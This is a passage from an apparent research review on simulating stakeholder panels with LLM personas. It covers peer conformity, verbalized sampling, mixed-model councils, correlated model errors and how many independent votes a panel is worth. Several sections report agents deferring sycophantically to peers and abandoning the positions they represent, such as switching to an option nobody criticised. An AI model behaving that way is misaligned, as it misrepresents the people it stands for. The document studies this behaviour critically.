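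Making turns anonymous removes a different kind of influence, that of labels showing who gave each answer. In *When Identity Skews Debate*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) had five agents on one model answer factual and reasoning questions. Each agent saw its own previous answer and one peer's. Among cases where the two answers differed, conformity was the share in which the agent switched to the peer's answer, and obstinacy was the share in which it kept its own. Since all the agents were copies of the same model, neither answer should have been better on average, so a gap between the two shares suggests that the labels influenced the agent's choice.

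In 18 of 20 combinations of model and test, the labels shifted agents toward the peer's answer. On medical questions, Qwen2.5-32B took the peer's answer 80.0% of the time and kept its own 19.2% of the time with labels, compared with 51.2% and 48.8% without them. Removing the labels reduced the rate at which agents gave up right answers for a peer's wrong ones by 64.3%, but reduced the rate of corrections by only 14.9%.

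That is a good result for a factual question but less attractive for a stakeholder panel, because an agent that chooses almost evenly between its own position and someone else's isn't representing anybody. Hiding the other speakers' names while leaving the agent's own turns marked would be a compromise, but it could make the agent give way more often, since naming another participant as the source made arguments less persuasive in the Korean experiment. The models, questions and prompts were all different, so the direction of the effect has to be tested again in any new set-up.

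A more elaborate method controls what each agent reads. In *Group Perspective Matters*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2026) train a system to select which peers an agent refers to in a debate, aiming to limit blind conformity. In a negotiation, this selection could protect the tenants' persona from pressure, but it could also prevent that persona from seeing the developer's best offer.

### Asking for several answers with probabilities

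All these methods act on a persona after it has taken a position. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, try to widen the range of positions that the model produces in the first place. They trace the narrow range partly to the people whose preferences train the model. Readers tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process, so between two equally good answers they favour the more typical one. Zhang and colleagues write the resulting score, or reward, roughly as

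reward = true quality + α × log(probability of the answer before this training)

If α is above zero, typical answers earn a bonus. Zhang and colleagues estimated α at 0.57 and 0.65 from 6,874 pairs of answers that annotators had rated as equally correct. They measured how typical each answer was using two base models, which are trained only to predict text.

Training that maximises this reward changes the probabilities of equally good answers as follows:

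new probability ∝ (old probability)^γ, where γ = 1 + α / β

Here β is the strength of a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. As an invented example, suppose the model's tenant would originally have worried most about rent 50% of the time, noise 30% and losing neighbours 20%. If α is twice β, then γ is 3. Cubing the three probabilities and rescaling them to add up to 100% gives about 78%, 17% and 5%. The order of the concerns hasn't changed, but most simulated tenants now mention rent, and the share who mention losing neighbours has fallen from one in five to about one in twenty.

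Zhang and colleagues measured the variety of poems from successive versions of one model. Variety was 45.4% for the base model, 20.8% after training on example answers and 10.8% after preference training. The second drop fits their account, but the first was larger and happened before any preference training, so a bias toward typical text can explain only part of the loss.

The proposed remedy is to ask for several answers with their probabilities, such as five jokes about coffee instead of one. A request for one joke tends to produce the most typical joke, while a request for a distribution should produce something closer to the range the model learned before the later training. Across poems, stories and jokes, the output was 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as with direct requests. On the poem test, variety stayed at around 30% even after preference training.

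Asking for probabilities may not be essential to verbalized sampling. When people rated the variety of pairs of jokes from 1 to 4, direct requests averaged 1.83 and verbalized sampling averaged 3.01, but asking for five jokes without probabilities averaged 2.93. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) also reports that verbalized sampling performs about the same as, or worse than, asking for many answers at once. With up to 100 answers to simple questions, one version of the plain request covered 92.8% of the possible answers with GPT-4o, compared with 87.2% when the request included probabilities. For Llama 8B, the figures were 92.4% and 93.8%.

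Zhang and colleagues also tested verbalized sampling on personas, using human conversations in which one person tries to persuade another to donate to Save the Children. They gave a model the persona of the person being persuaded and had GPT-4.1 do the persuading. With verbalized sampling, the distribution of donations was closer to the human one, and the simulated donors resisted and changed their minds in more human-like ways. GPT-4.1 with this prompt matched a smaller model fine-tuned on the human conversations.

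This is better evidence than a rise in variety alone, because Zhang and colleagues compared the outcome with what people did. But it concerns one decision by one person, with a persona based on a real participant. Tenants deciding whether to give up their homes may differ from the model's predictions in other ways.

### More variety, and whose

In a survey, each persona can divide its answer among the options. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026) describes agents that might give 30% to one option and 70% to another, and then averages the percentages across the group. A negotiator has to give one reply at a time, so a planner would need to sample each reply from a list of possible ones and run the negotiation many times. The range of outcomes would be more informative than a single transcript, though every reply would still depend on how the model represents tenants.

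Matching the spread of real answers wouldn't show that any persona resembled a particular person. *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026) reports that asking directly how a population would answer, without simulating respondents, can match published survey totals better than a panel of personas does. Adding variety can also make answers too diverse. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds that a model's answers can be more or less diverse than the target, depending on the model and the data.

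*More Is Not More* (Yao, 2026) compared several simple ways of getting more varied opinions from seven models, using 100 open-ended questions from real users. Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 or telling the model to consider diverse perspectives had almost no effect. A one-sentence role, such as "You are an elementary school teacher", increased variety 2.5 times as much as the best of these simple methods. Adding age, race, gender and location to the role didn't consistently help, and on three models it reduced variety.

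Assigning separate roles produces a wider range of views than one voice would. The comparison didn't include verbalized sampling or a check against real teachers' views, and the paper calls wide coverage a prerequisite for faithful simulation, not a guarantee of it. In the street dispute, twenty tenant personas might raise twenty different concerns and still miss the damp in the stairwell that the real tenants have complained about for years.

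## Giving each value perspective a different model

Changing the instructions or the sampling still leaves the same model behind every persona. A planner could instead run the tenants' persona on one company's model and the developer's on another's, so that the same model's habits don't shape both sides. Mixing models weakened consensus in Okawa's experiments, but her agents didn't represent anyone. In *Preserving Disagreement*, Sela (2026) tested the idea on policy questions with the AI Council, a system in which each agent represents a value such as security or simplicity.

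Three advocates each argue for a different policy option. They present their cases, criticise the other two options and then defend their own. Seven evaluators read the whole debate and rank the options according to their assigned values. The evaluators never see each other's rankings, so they can't copy each other, but they all read the same arguments.

One scenario is about how child welfare services should balance keeping families together with keeping children safe. The options are an intensive programme with small caseloads and frequent home visits, placement outside the home, and standard practice with large caseloads. The intensive programme is an obvious favourite because it offers families the most help. The other scenario has no obvious favourite. It is about how cities should deal with unaffordable housing, and its options are strict rent control, looser zoning rules with incentives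 to build, and more public housing paid for by new taxes.

In the single-model version, all the advocates and evaluators ran on Mistral-7B. In the mixed version, the evaluators ran on seven different small models, most of them with 7 to 9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and the advocates used different models too. Sela ran the single-model version 25 times and the mixed version 35 times on each scenario, for a total of 120 deliberations.

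### Measuring concentration

Sela's main measure, first-choice concentration, counts the first-choice votes for the leading option and compares them with an even split. With seven evaluators and three options, an even split would be 7/3 votes each, so

concentration = (votes for the leading option − 7/3) / (7 − 7/3)

If the leading option gets four votes, for example, the concentration is 1.67 / 4.67, or 35.7%. Seven votes can't divide evenly among three options, so the lowest possible value is 14.3%, for a 3–2–2 split. Five votes give 57.1%, six give 78.6% and seven give 100%. (The formula printed in the paper rounds 7/3 down to 2, but the values the paper lists fit only the unrounded version.) The measure differs from the leading option's share of the vote, which can't fall below a third.

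| | One model | Seven models | Seven models, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child welfare | 70.9% | 46.1% | 40.8% |
| Housing | 46.0% | 22.9% | 26.6% |

Using seven models instead of one reduced the leading option's average vote count from about 5.6 to 4.5 on child welfare, and from 4.5 to 3.4 on housing. Both drops are too large to be chance. On child welfare, the intensive programme still won 32 of the 35 mixed-model deliberations, compared with all 25 single-model ones. On housing, the single-model panel favoured public housing in 23 of 25 runs. The mixed panel favoured rent control in 15 runs, public housing in 12 and looser zoning in 3, with 5 ties.

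### Weighting evaluators by their reasoning

The last column of the table comes from a second step, which Sela applied to the same 35 mixed deliberations. A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4, read each evaluator's reasoning and the name and definition of its assigned value, but not the rankings or the debate. It then gave a coherence score from 0 to 1 for how well the reasoning fitted the value.

These scores determine how much each ranking counts. An evaluator normally gives 2 points to its first choice, 1 to its second and none to its third. The second step multiplies those points by the evaluator's coherence score. The next table shows how the evaluators behaved in the housing scenario.

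| Value | Model | Most common choice | How often | Average coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | DeepSeek-R1-8B | Looser zoning | 74% | 0.95 |
| Risk tolerance | Mistral-NeMo | Looser zoning | 74% | 0.86 |
| Security | Qwen3-8B, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, Gemma2-9B | Rent control | 67% | 0.72 |
| Pragmatism | Mistral-7B | Public housing | 91% | 0.63 |
| Simplicity | Dolphin3-8B | Rent control | 49% | 0.61 |

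With average scores, the performance evaluator's first choice is worth 1.90 points and the simplicity evaluator's is worth 1.22. The two most coherent evaluators usually preferred the same option, looser zoning, so the weights gave more influence to evaluators that already agreed. On child welfare, the least coherent evaluators, those for pragmatism and simplicity, mostly chose the same option as the majority. Reducing their influence gave more weight to the evaluators that disagreed, and concentration fell.

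The rise on housing could be chance, and Sela doesn't explain how the weights enter the concentration figure, since they don't change the number of first-choice votes. Weighting did change which option had the most points in 19 of the 35 housing deliberations. As with the facilitators in the donation experiment, this step often changed the decision but had little effect on a measure of agreement.

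The coherence scores were fairly consistent. Claude gave similar scores when it rated the same reasoning twice, and GPT-5.2 ranked the evaluators in much the same order. But a score may also depend on how easily an option can be described in a value's vocabulary. An evaluator for security can easily call a family programme "stable" and "proven", but finds it harder to describe looser zoning that way.

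A good score doesn't imply a settled preference either. On child welfare, the performance evaluator averaged 0.91 for coherence, yet it picked its most common choice, the intensive programme, in only 49% of runs. It could evidently justify more than one option in terms of its value. Sela recommends reporting the results with and without the weights. This is sensible because a group would otherwise lose influence merely because a weaker model represented it.

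### Evaluators who fled from criticism

Three earlier versions of the second step asked the evaluators to reconsider, and all three failed. In the first, each evaluator read summaries of the others' criticisms. After reading several persuasive objections at once, the evaluators switched to whichever option nobody had criticised, typically one that none of them had originally supported. This increased the false agreement that the step was meant to correct.

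The same could happen in the street dispute. If the tenants' persona attacks plan A and the developer's persona attacks plan B, both may switch to plan C, which neither cared enough about to discuss. The transcript would then show unanimous support for a plan that no real party had backed.

In the second version, each evaluator read only the criticism from a value that should conflict with its own. The security evaluator, for example, might read only the risk tolerance evaluator's criticism. Even a single objection led some evaluators to change their votes, and more did so after a second round. In the third version, the evaluators reread their own reasoning and checked whether it fitted their value, and no votes changed in 10 test runs. This fits the Korean experiment, in which agents rarely changed their position when they could see what it had been.

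Sela concludes that models of this size either keep or give up their position entirely, without weighing an objection and rejecting it. The final design therefore keeps the evaluators apart. That protects their disagreement but makes the AI Council more like a poll taken after a debate than a negotiation, because the evaluators never have to reach an agreement.

### Is it the model or the role?

Sela attributes the lower concentration to the variety of models. The comparison can't establish this, because it includes only one single-model panel. Mistral-7B may be an unusually uniform model, and seven copies of Gemma or Qwen might have disagreed as much as the mixed panel. Changing the advocates' models also changed the debate the evaluators read.

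Each role in the mixed panel was always assigned the same model, so a preference could come from the role or the model. The evaluator for pragmatism ran on Mistral-7B and chose public housing 91% of the time. Public housing also usually won when Mistral-7B played all seven evaluators, whatever their values. The pragmatism evaluator's preference may therefore come from the model rather than the role.

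Three evaluators shared the value of security, partly by accident, and each ran on a different model. On child welfare, the one on Gemma consistently preferred established methods, while the one on Qwen2.5-Coder often drifted into arguments about performance. Sela correctly presents this as evidence that different models produce different behaviour. But it is also a problem for representation, because evaluators representing the same interest shouldn't disagree just because different companies built their models.

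Swapping the models between personas would show whether a disagreement comes from the roles or the models. Suppose the tenants' persona on model X opposes a plan and the developer's persona on model Y supports it. After a swap, the opposition should stay with the tenants if it comes from the role, and move to the developer if it comes from model X. With seven values and seven models, seven panels are enough for every model to represent every value once.

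Roytburg and Ippolito (2026), in *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, swapped the models running the personas in 214 simulations of a small social network. They based the personas on agents from Moltbook, a real network for AI agents, and counted the comments on each agent's posts. In networks with four models, the model explained 31.7% of the variation in comments per post and the persona 5.6%. On average, the same persona received 11.5 comments per post when it ran on gpt-oss-20b and 8.9 on Magistral-Small.

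The relative influence of model and persona depended on which models took part. With only two models in a network, the two mattered about equally (10.2% for the model and 8.6% for the persona), and without the runs that included GLM-4, the persona mattered more. Attracting comments is different from choosing a policy, but the result suggests that the tenants could get a more engaging spokesman than the shopkeepers because of how the planner assigned the models, a risk that single-model panels don't have.

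Roles have some effect on their own. In Yao's comparison, a one-sentence role widened the range of opinions from each of the seven models. Sela states that mixing models has a larger effect than prompts alone can achieve, but the experiment didn't compare different role instructions, so this claim remains untested.

### Noise, and the missing stakeholders

Weak models might also disagree because their answers are erratic. If seven evaluators each picked one of three options at random, the average concentration would be 28.8%. The mixed panel's concentration on housing was lower, at 22.9%, so random voting can't be the whole explanation. The panel's votes split more evenly because most evaluators had fairly stable preferences for different options. Noise may have contributed more on child welfare, where the performance evaluator chose its favourite in only about half of the runs.

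No people took part in the deliberations, so the correct level of agreement is unknown. Social workers with different priorities might well agree on the intensive programme, in which case the single-model panel's 70.9% would be closer to the truth than the mixed panel's 46.1%. Sela treats the remaining agreement as a failure and attributes it to the advocates' arguments, because concentration was still 48.6% after the options were rewritten to be equally appealing. That result suggests that the wording didn't cause the agreement, but the cause could be either the arguments or a preference that all the models share. Telling these apart would require evaluators who rank the options without reading a debate.

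The roles also represent values, not people. A real tenant may care about security, cost and simplicity at once, and also about staying near a particular school. Even if a panel kept its seven values perfectly distinct, researchers would still have to show that those values divide people the way the evaluators divided.

### A mixed panel that reached consensus more often

In *Peer Identity Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Evaluation* (Dietrich, 2026), the mixed panel reached consensus more often than any single-model panel, which seems to contradict the AI Council. A critical, a balanced and a charitable agent scored 30 political statements (for example, that rent control protects tenants from displacement) for factual argument, respect for others and emotional appeal. If their scores differed by more than a set amount, they read each other's scores and reasons and could revise their own.

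Each panel scored every statement five times. The second column of figures shows the consensus rate that Dietrich reports, which covers only the runs that went to a second round. The first and last columns are calculated from the counts in the paper.

| Panel | Agreed at once | Agreed after a second round, among the rest | Agreed in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36% | 45% | 65% |
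| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10% | 30% | 37% |
| GPT-5.2 | 61% | 45% | 79% |
| All three models | 30% | 61% | 73% |

Sela's concentration measure reflects how similar the evaluators' judgments were when they voted independently, while Dietrich's consensus rate reflects how often agents that initially disagreed came to agree after an exchange. A mixed panel could easily start with more disagreement and also resolve more of it. Dietrich regards a high consensus rate as a strength, whereas Sela regards concentration as a fault.

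The agents in the first column had not yet seen each other's scores, so that column is the closest match to the AI Council. There, the mixed panel agreed less often than the GPT or Claude panels, but three times as often as the Gemini panel. Whether mixing models seems to reduce agreement therefore depends heavily on which single-model panel it is compared with, and Sela had only one for comparison.

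Dietrich mainly tested whether agents defer more when they know which model is speaking. With all model names hidden, agents moved toward each other's scores slightly less in the single-model panels and slightly more in the mixed one, but none of these differences was statistically significant. Dietrich also credits the mixed panel with less sycophancy. On the paper's own scale, however, the mixed panel's agents moved toward their peers more (0.35) than the Claude panel's (0.22), though less than the Gemini panel's (0.41) and the GPT panel's (0.64).

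### How different are the models?

Mixing models can help only as far as the models differ. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 100 open-ended requests to 25 models and collected 50 answers to each request from every model. The average cosine similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote phrases such as "Elevate your iPhone with our". The 50 most similar answers to a request came from about eight different models on average. Jiang and colleagues warn that a group of models may not be truly diverse if its members share much of their training.

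Like the similarity of 0.88 between the analyst and the ethicist, these figures need a baseline. The only baseline in *Artificial Hivemind* comes from answers to unrelated requests, which have little in common. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) made a stricter one from the original answers by pairing answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as one that compared time to a river and one that compared it to a thief. The typical similarity of such pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, so a score of 0.71 between two companies' models doesn't mean that their answers expressed the same idea.

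Some excess similarity remained. Pairs in the original data exceeded a similarity of 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas. But that figure comes from repeated answers by a single model, so it is weaker evidence of similarity between different companies' models.

Counting ideas avoids the problem with similarity scores. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, and 80.5% of the 750 answers compared time to a river. People might do the same, since the comparison is ancient. The researchers tried to collect human answers, but suspected that a language model had written most of them.

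### Wrong in the same way

Questions with right answers provide a better baseline, because two models that guess independently should often make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard (71 models), where chance would give 33%, and 42% of the time on the other (349 models), where chance would give 13%.

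Models from the same company were somewhat more alike. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. The AI Council's small models may therefore disagree more than the larger ones a planner would probably use today.

Some wrong answers are tempting, and people might choose them too. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model had the right answer 98.4% of the time, but that answer often lost the vote.

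Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted particular jobs, which is closer to a question of judgment. The models' ratings tended to differ from the researchers' own in the same direction, and these differences had a correlation of about 0.65 for models from different companies. Part of this may come from the human ratings, because if a person rated one résumé too strictly, every model will look too generous.

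A simulation of hiring with these models avoids that problem. Twenty employers each used a randomly chosen model to pick the top quarter of applicants for interview. All twenty rejected about 20% of applicants, compared with the 0.3% or so expected if they had chosen independently at random. Not all of this overlap is an error, since good candidates should appeal to many employers, but a different model would often have given an applicant the same answer.

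Several newer studies estimate how many independent votes a large panel is worth, in the sense that Batra and colleagues used. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) and *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) used language tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. *SynthAVE* (2026) had models check labels for products in online shops, and *Hidden Clones* (2026) tested models that answer questions about images. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked models for rough estimates of quantities.

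| Task | Size of the panel | Worth in independent votes |
|---|---|---|
| Language, nine judges | 9 | about 2 |
| Language, 32 judges | 32 | 2.0–2.2 |
| Product labels | 21 | 2.6 |
| Questions about images | 17 | 2.9 |
| Rough estimates, small models | 30 | 1.7 |

Adding more models soon helps very little. In the study of nine judges, the last four added only 0.22 of a vote. Choosing models from different families (groups of related models, usually from one developer) helps somewhat. The correlation between judges' errors was 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families in *SynthAVE*, and 0.67 and 0.53 in *Hidden Clones*. But for the small models' estimates, the correlation across models was 0.59, and family made no detectable difference. The AI Council's seven models included two from Qwen and two from Mistral, so the selection could have been more varied.

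A panel can still be useful when its members' errors overlap. The panel of 21 product-label judges did better than any of its members, but the best of the nine language judges matched or beat its panel on every test.

These correlations come from tasks with right answers. Models that share factual errors could still rank housing policies differently, as the AI Council's models did, but they could also share mistaken assumptions about the people they represent. For example, a panel that mixed the models from the Shin-Kori replay would probably still have voted to halt the reactors.

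## What the experiments share and what agreement among personas can show

The experiments so far used such different tasks, models and measures that averaging their rates of agreement makes little sense. This table compares twelve of the experiments.

| Experiment | Model | Human comparison | Could the agents see each other? | Direction of the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party debates | GPT-3.5, small open models | None | Yes | Unknown, but toward the model's own view |
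| Card task | DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3-14B | 100 groups | Yes, except in one control | Too much agreement |
| Classroom discussion of AI hiring | A local open model | 5 groups | Yes | Too little agreement |
| Contested statements | Small open models, GPT-4o-mini | 697 groups | Yes | Too much agreement, mixed after fine-tuning |
| Korean policy questions | GPT-6-sol and five others | Surveys, but no debates | Yes, except in monologues | Opinions too uniform before anyone spoke |
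| Shin-Kori reactors | The same six | A panel of 471 | Yes, except in monologues | Majority on the opposite side |
| Citizens' assembly topics | 11 configurations | 12 assemblies | Yes, except in a third of runs | Too alike without personas, too far apart with them |
| Jersey dispute | Four models | 248 conversations | Yes | Too many deals or too few, depending on the model |
| Multiple-choice questions | GPT-4o and two others | None | In two of three runs | Unknown |
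| Analyst against ethicist | Llama-3.2-3B | None | Yes | Unknown |
| Peacemakers and troublemakers | Qwen3-32B, Llama 3.3-70B | None | Yes | Unknown |
| AI Council | Mistral-7B, or seven small models | None | Not the evaluators | Unknown |

Of the seven experiments that compared agents with people, three found too much agreement or uniformity, and the other four found a different or mixed result. Few experiments both included people and tested why agents agree. Taubenfeld and colleagues' fine-tuned model and Hao and colleagues' repeated questions are good evidence of why agents agree, but neither experiment included people. Most of the experiments that did include people don't establish the cause. The main exceptions are the experiments by Shao and by Jang and colleagues, which compared agents with people and also ran the agents without letting them see each other.

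### Four sources of agreement

At least four things can lead agents to the same answer: the model's own view, the instability of its answers when a question is repeated, agents adopting their peers' answers, and the model's competence at the task. Different controls can separate these causes.

Taubenfeld and colleagues isolated the effect of the model's own view by fine-tuning the model to change that view while keeping the life stories, topics and format the same. The Korean debates complicate this, because a model can favour one side when it writes as a detailed persona and the other side when it has no persona.

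Competence is easiest to see in the card task. When Shao's reasoning agents changed their answers, 85.6% of the changes were toward the correct cards and 37.5% were toward the group's current majority (a change could count as both). For the chat agents, the figures were 54.8% and 40.5%. Agreement through competence also rises steeply with skill. If four agents working alone each solve the puzzle 70% of the time, all four solve it in 24% of groups, and if the rate is 98%, all four solve it in 92%. The 70% and 98% rates are invented, but they give results close to what Shao found with messages hidden, when 26.3% of the chat groups and 91.0% of the reasoning groups agreed on the correct cards.

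On a question with a right answer, the model is competent if its own view is correct, which can only be checked against an answer key. The street dispute has no answer key, so if every persona ends up favouring plan A, the planner can't tell whether their agreement reflects the plan's merits or only the model's bias towards it.

Instability, which Hao and colleagues isolated by having agents reconsider alone, leads to agreement only when something else, such as the model's own view, pulls the changes in the same direction. Otherwise, the changes can go in any direction. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, agents on 15 open models made rough estimates of quantities and then revised them twice. The middle half of a team's initial estimates typically spanned a factor of 1.7. After the agents had revised alone, it spanned a factor of 2.7, and after they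 had read each other's answers, only 1.1.

Hao and colleagues' method also gives the clearest measure of peer adoption, because it counts only agents that kept their answer when they reconsidered alone. On policy questions, Jang and colleagues came closest to separating the sources, because they combined repeated surveys, sealed monologues and answers given without a persona.

### Why hiding the other agents mattered only in some experiments

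Making messages visible raised full consensus in the card task by 56 points in chat mode but only 9 points in reasoning mode. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between those two effects is 35 to 59 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. In the Korean debates, hiding the other agents hardly changed the outcome in most rooms.

These results are consistent if interaction matters mainly when the agents would not have reached the same conclusion alone. The reasoning agents solved the puzzle separately, and the Korean agents drifted separately to the same policy. Many of the chat agents, when left alone, kept their assigned answers or made different mistakes, so there were more answers that messages could change.

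The number of possible answers may matter too. Four cards allow 15 different selections if at least one is turned over, while each Korean question offered two policies. Agents who abandon their starting answers are much more likely to agree by chance when there is only one alternative.

Reminding agents of their starting position doesn't explain the difference by itself, since most of the Korean agents kept their position when reminded, but only about a third of Shao's chat agents did. The most likely reason is that a good argument can prove a choice of cards wrong, but not a preference for tax breaks over cash. No experiment has yet tested this by giving one model both kinds of question with the same prompts.

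A planner can at least run the same check on the street dispute. If the tenants' persona comes to support plan A in a sealed monologue, the developer's offer did not cause the change, even if the debate reads convincingly.

### Groups that agreed too little

The classroom discussion of AI in hiring is the clearest case of too little agreement, but it is also the weakest evidence in the table because it was so small. To check whether the agents had closed the gap between students with and without job-hunting experience, Shao randomly shuffled which agents counted as experienced. In the two versions without reminders, a change as large as the observed one appeared in 19% and 29% of the shuffles, so those agents may not have closed the gap at all. The change among the students themselves was far too large to be due to chance.

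Simulated groups outside the classroom experiment also agreed less than people did. Gemini's agents walked away from the jersey dispute four times as often as people did. Flechtner's personas, which were based on clusters of real participants, did not move closer together on policy, although the participants themselves did.

### How many voices a panel is worth

How much agreement among six personas adds to the answer of one depends on whether they make the same mistakes. A persona's mistake is the difference between its answer and what the party it represents would have said, such as how much more the tenants' persona likes the plan than the tenants do.

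Suppose that each of n agents makes errors with the same variance, σ², and that the errors of any two agents have the same correlation, r. The variance of the agents' average error is then

variance of the average = [nσ² + n(n − 1)rσ²] / n² = σ² × [1 + (n − 1)r] / n

The first term in the square brackets adds up the agents' separate variances. The second adds the part they share, once for each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs. If m agents were independent, the variance of their average would be σ² / m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent agents that the panel is worth:

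effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* and similar studies take this formula from the survey statistician Leslie Kish. The calculation of effective voters for three debating agents was a special case of it. Six agents with r = 0.8 count as 6 / 5, or 1.2, effective voters. Adding more agents moves the result toward 1 / r, here 1.25, so a hundred personas would provide hardly more effective voters than six personas do.

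*Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) gives a simple way to picture r. With probability r, a single outcome makes all the agents right or all of them wrong. Otherwise, each agent is right or wrong independently. Suppose six agents answer a yes-or-no question and each is wrong 30% of the time. If their errors are independent, a unanimous answer is right 99.4% of the time. If r is 0.8, a unanimous answer is right 70.8% of the time, barely more than the 70% for one agent.

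Several studies have measured the correlation on tasks with right answers. The last two columns apply the formula to their figures.

| Agents | Task | r | Six agents count as | Any number counts as at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of one model | Rough estimates | 0.91 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Three personas on one model | Checking claims against evidence | 0.67 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Personas with less concrete perspectives | Comparing stories | 0.46 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
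| Personas with more concrete perspectives | Comparing stories | 0.39 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| Nine different models, no personas | Language | 0.39 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

The first row comes from *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*. The agents had not yet seen each other's answers, and once the analysis removed the average error on each question, the correlation between teammates' remaining errors was close to zero. This suggests that they shared whatever mistake the model tends to make on that question. Averaging thirty agents therefore reduced the error of a typical model by only 1.7%. Raising the temperature from 0.4 to 1.0 made the estimates about four times as spread out, on a logarithmic scale, but changed the teams' error by about 1% at most. More varied answers are therefore not necessarily more independent. All the models were open, with at most 72 billion parameters,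 and none played a persona.

The second row does involve personas. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), a skeptic, an advocate and a domain expert judged whether evidence supported a claim. The 0.67 is the average of the three pairs' error correlations over six datasets, which varied widely. The advocate and the expert made similar errors on every dataset (0.67 to 0.93), but the skeptic's errors correlated with the advocate's at 0.98 on one dataset and only 0.29 on another. An opposing role can therefore make a panel's errors more independent on some material and have almost no effect on other material.

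A low correlation between agents' errors isn't always beneficial, since an agent can also make different errors by answering carelessly. The test is whether the group becomes more accurate, as it did in *Multiperspectivity as a Resource for Narrative Similarity Prediction* (2026), which used personas on three models. The personas with more concrete perspectives usually did worse individually, but their majority vote was more accurate than that of the other personas. This is some of the best evidence that well-specified roles can add information.

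Similar wording is a poorer guide. *Representational Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Committees* (Patel, 2026) reports an average similarity of 0.888 between the written reasoning of three copies of one model, which were given different roles and 100 school maths problems. But two correct solutions to the same problem are bound to resemble each other, and a different embedding program raised the figure to 0.908, so neither number can be used as r in the formula.

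People share errors as well. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, ten people were equivalent to an estimated 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes on three language tasks, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine models. When the models reasoned step by step on one of the tasks, the average correlation between their errors rose from 0.39 to 0.46.

None of these studies compared personas with the parties they stood for. The Korean surveys allow a rough comparison, because Jang and colleagues published the answers of male and female personas next to those of real men and women. On climate technology, support was 40 points lower among male personas than among real men, and 37 points lower among female personas than among real women. On home loans, support was 48 points too high among male personas and 41 points too high among female personas. Across all eight questions, the correlation between the male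 and female personas' errors is 0.97, calculated from the published percentages.

That figure probably overstates the correlation between two individual personas, because each percentage averages out the differences among many of them. Men and women also aren't opposing parties to a dispute, and the personas of a tenant and a developer might err in different ways. But these are errors in representing people, which is what matters for a stakeholder panel. On these questions, a female persona added very little that could correct a male one.

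### How much a simulated agreement can show

The card task allows a more direct calculation, since each simulated group copied a real one. Consider the 45 groups in which every person spoke. The chance that a human group agrees, given that its simulated copy does, is

chance = share of groups where both agree / share where the simulated group agrees

The share where both agree can't be larger than the share where the human group agrees, so

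chance ≤ human rate / simulated rate

This gives 51.1 / 95.6, or 53.5%, for reasoning mode and 51.1 / 85.2, or 60.0%, for chat mode. Shao doesn't report these limits, which are calculated here from the published rates. Someone who knew how often such groups agree would put the chance at 51.1% without running any simulation. Seeing a reasoning-mode group agree can therefore raise the estimate by at most 2.4 percentage points, and seeing a chat-mode group agree can raise it by at most 8.9.

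It could also lower the estimate. Both groups must agree in at least 51.1 + 95.6 − 100 = 46.7% of cases, which puts the chance for the reasoning mode between 48.8% and 53.5%. The same calculation gives 42.6% to 60.0% for chat mode. Shao's overall rates don't show where in these ranges the true values lie.

With only 45 groups, the human agreement rate is uncertain by about 14 percentage points either way. The limit on what the simulation adds is less uncertain, because it depends only on how often the simulated groups agree. In reasoning mode they agree 95.6% of the time, so their agreement is weak evidence that humans would agree. It can multiply the chance of human agreement by at most 1 / 0.956, or 1.05, whatever the human rate is.

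A panel that agrees less often could in principle be more informative. Qwen3-14B's groups agreed 65.7% of the time, and the human groups agreed 57.0% of the time, counting only people who wrote something. Human groups could therefore have agreed in at most 87% of the cases where Qwen's did. The actual share could be much lower, because Qwen's groups might have agreed in quite different cases from the human ones.

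The reasoning applies to the street dispute, but the figures don't, because a planner doesn't know how often such parties agree in reality. If a persona panel reaches agreement in nearly every dispute it is given, its agreement in this one is almost worthless as evidence. The planner can find out how often the panel agrees without consulting any tenants.

### When disagreement survives

If a model pulls every persona toward the same view, an objection may deserve more attention than an agreement. Suppose the personas disagree in 8% of cases where the real parties would disagree and in 1% of cases where the real parties would agree. If the two kinds of case are equally common, a disagreement among the personas raises the chance of a real conflict from 50% to 0.08 / 0.09, or 89%. If the personas disagree equally often in both kinds, the chance stays at 50%.

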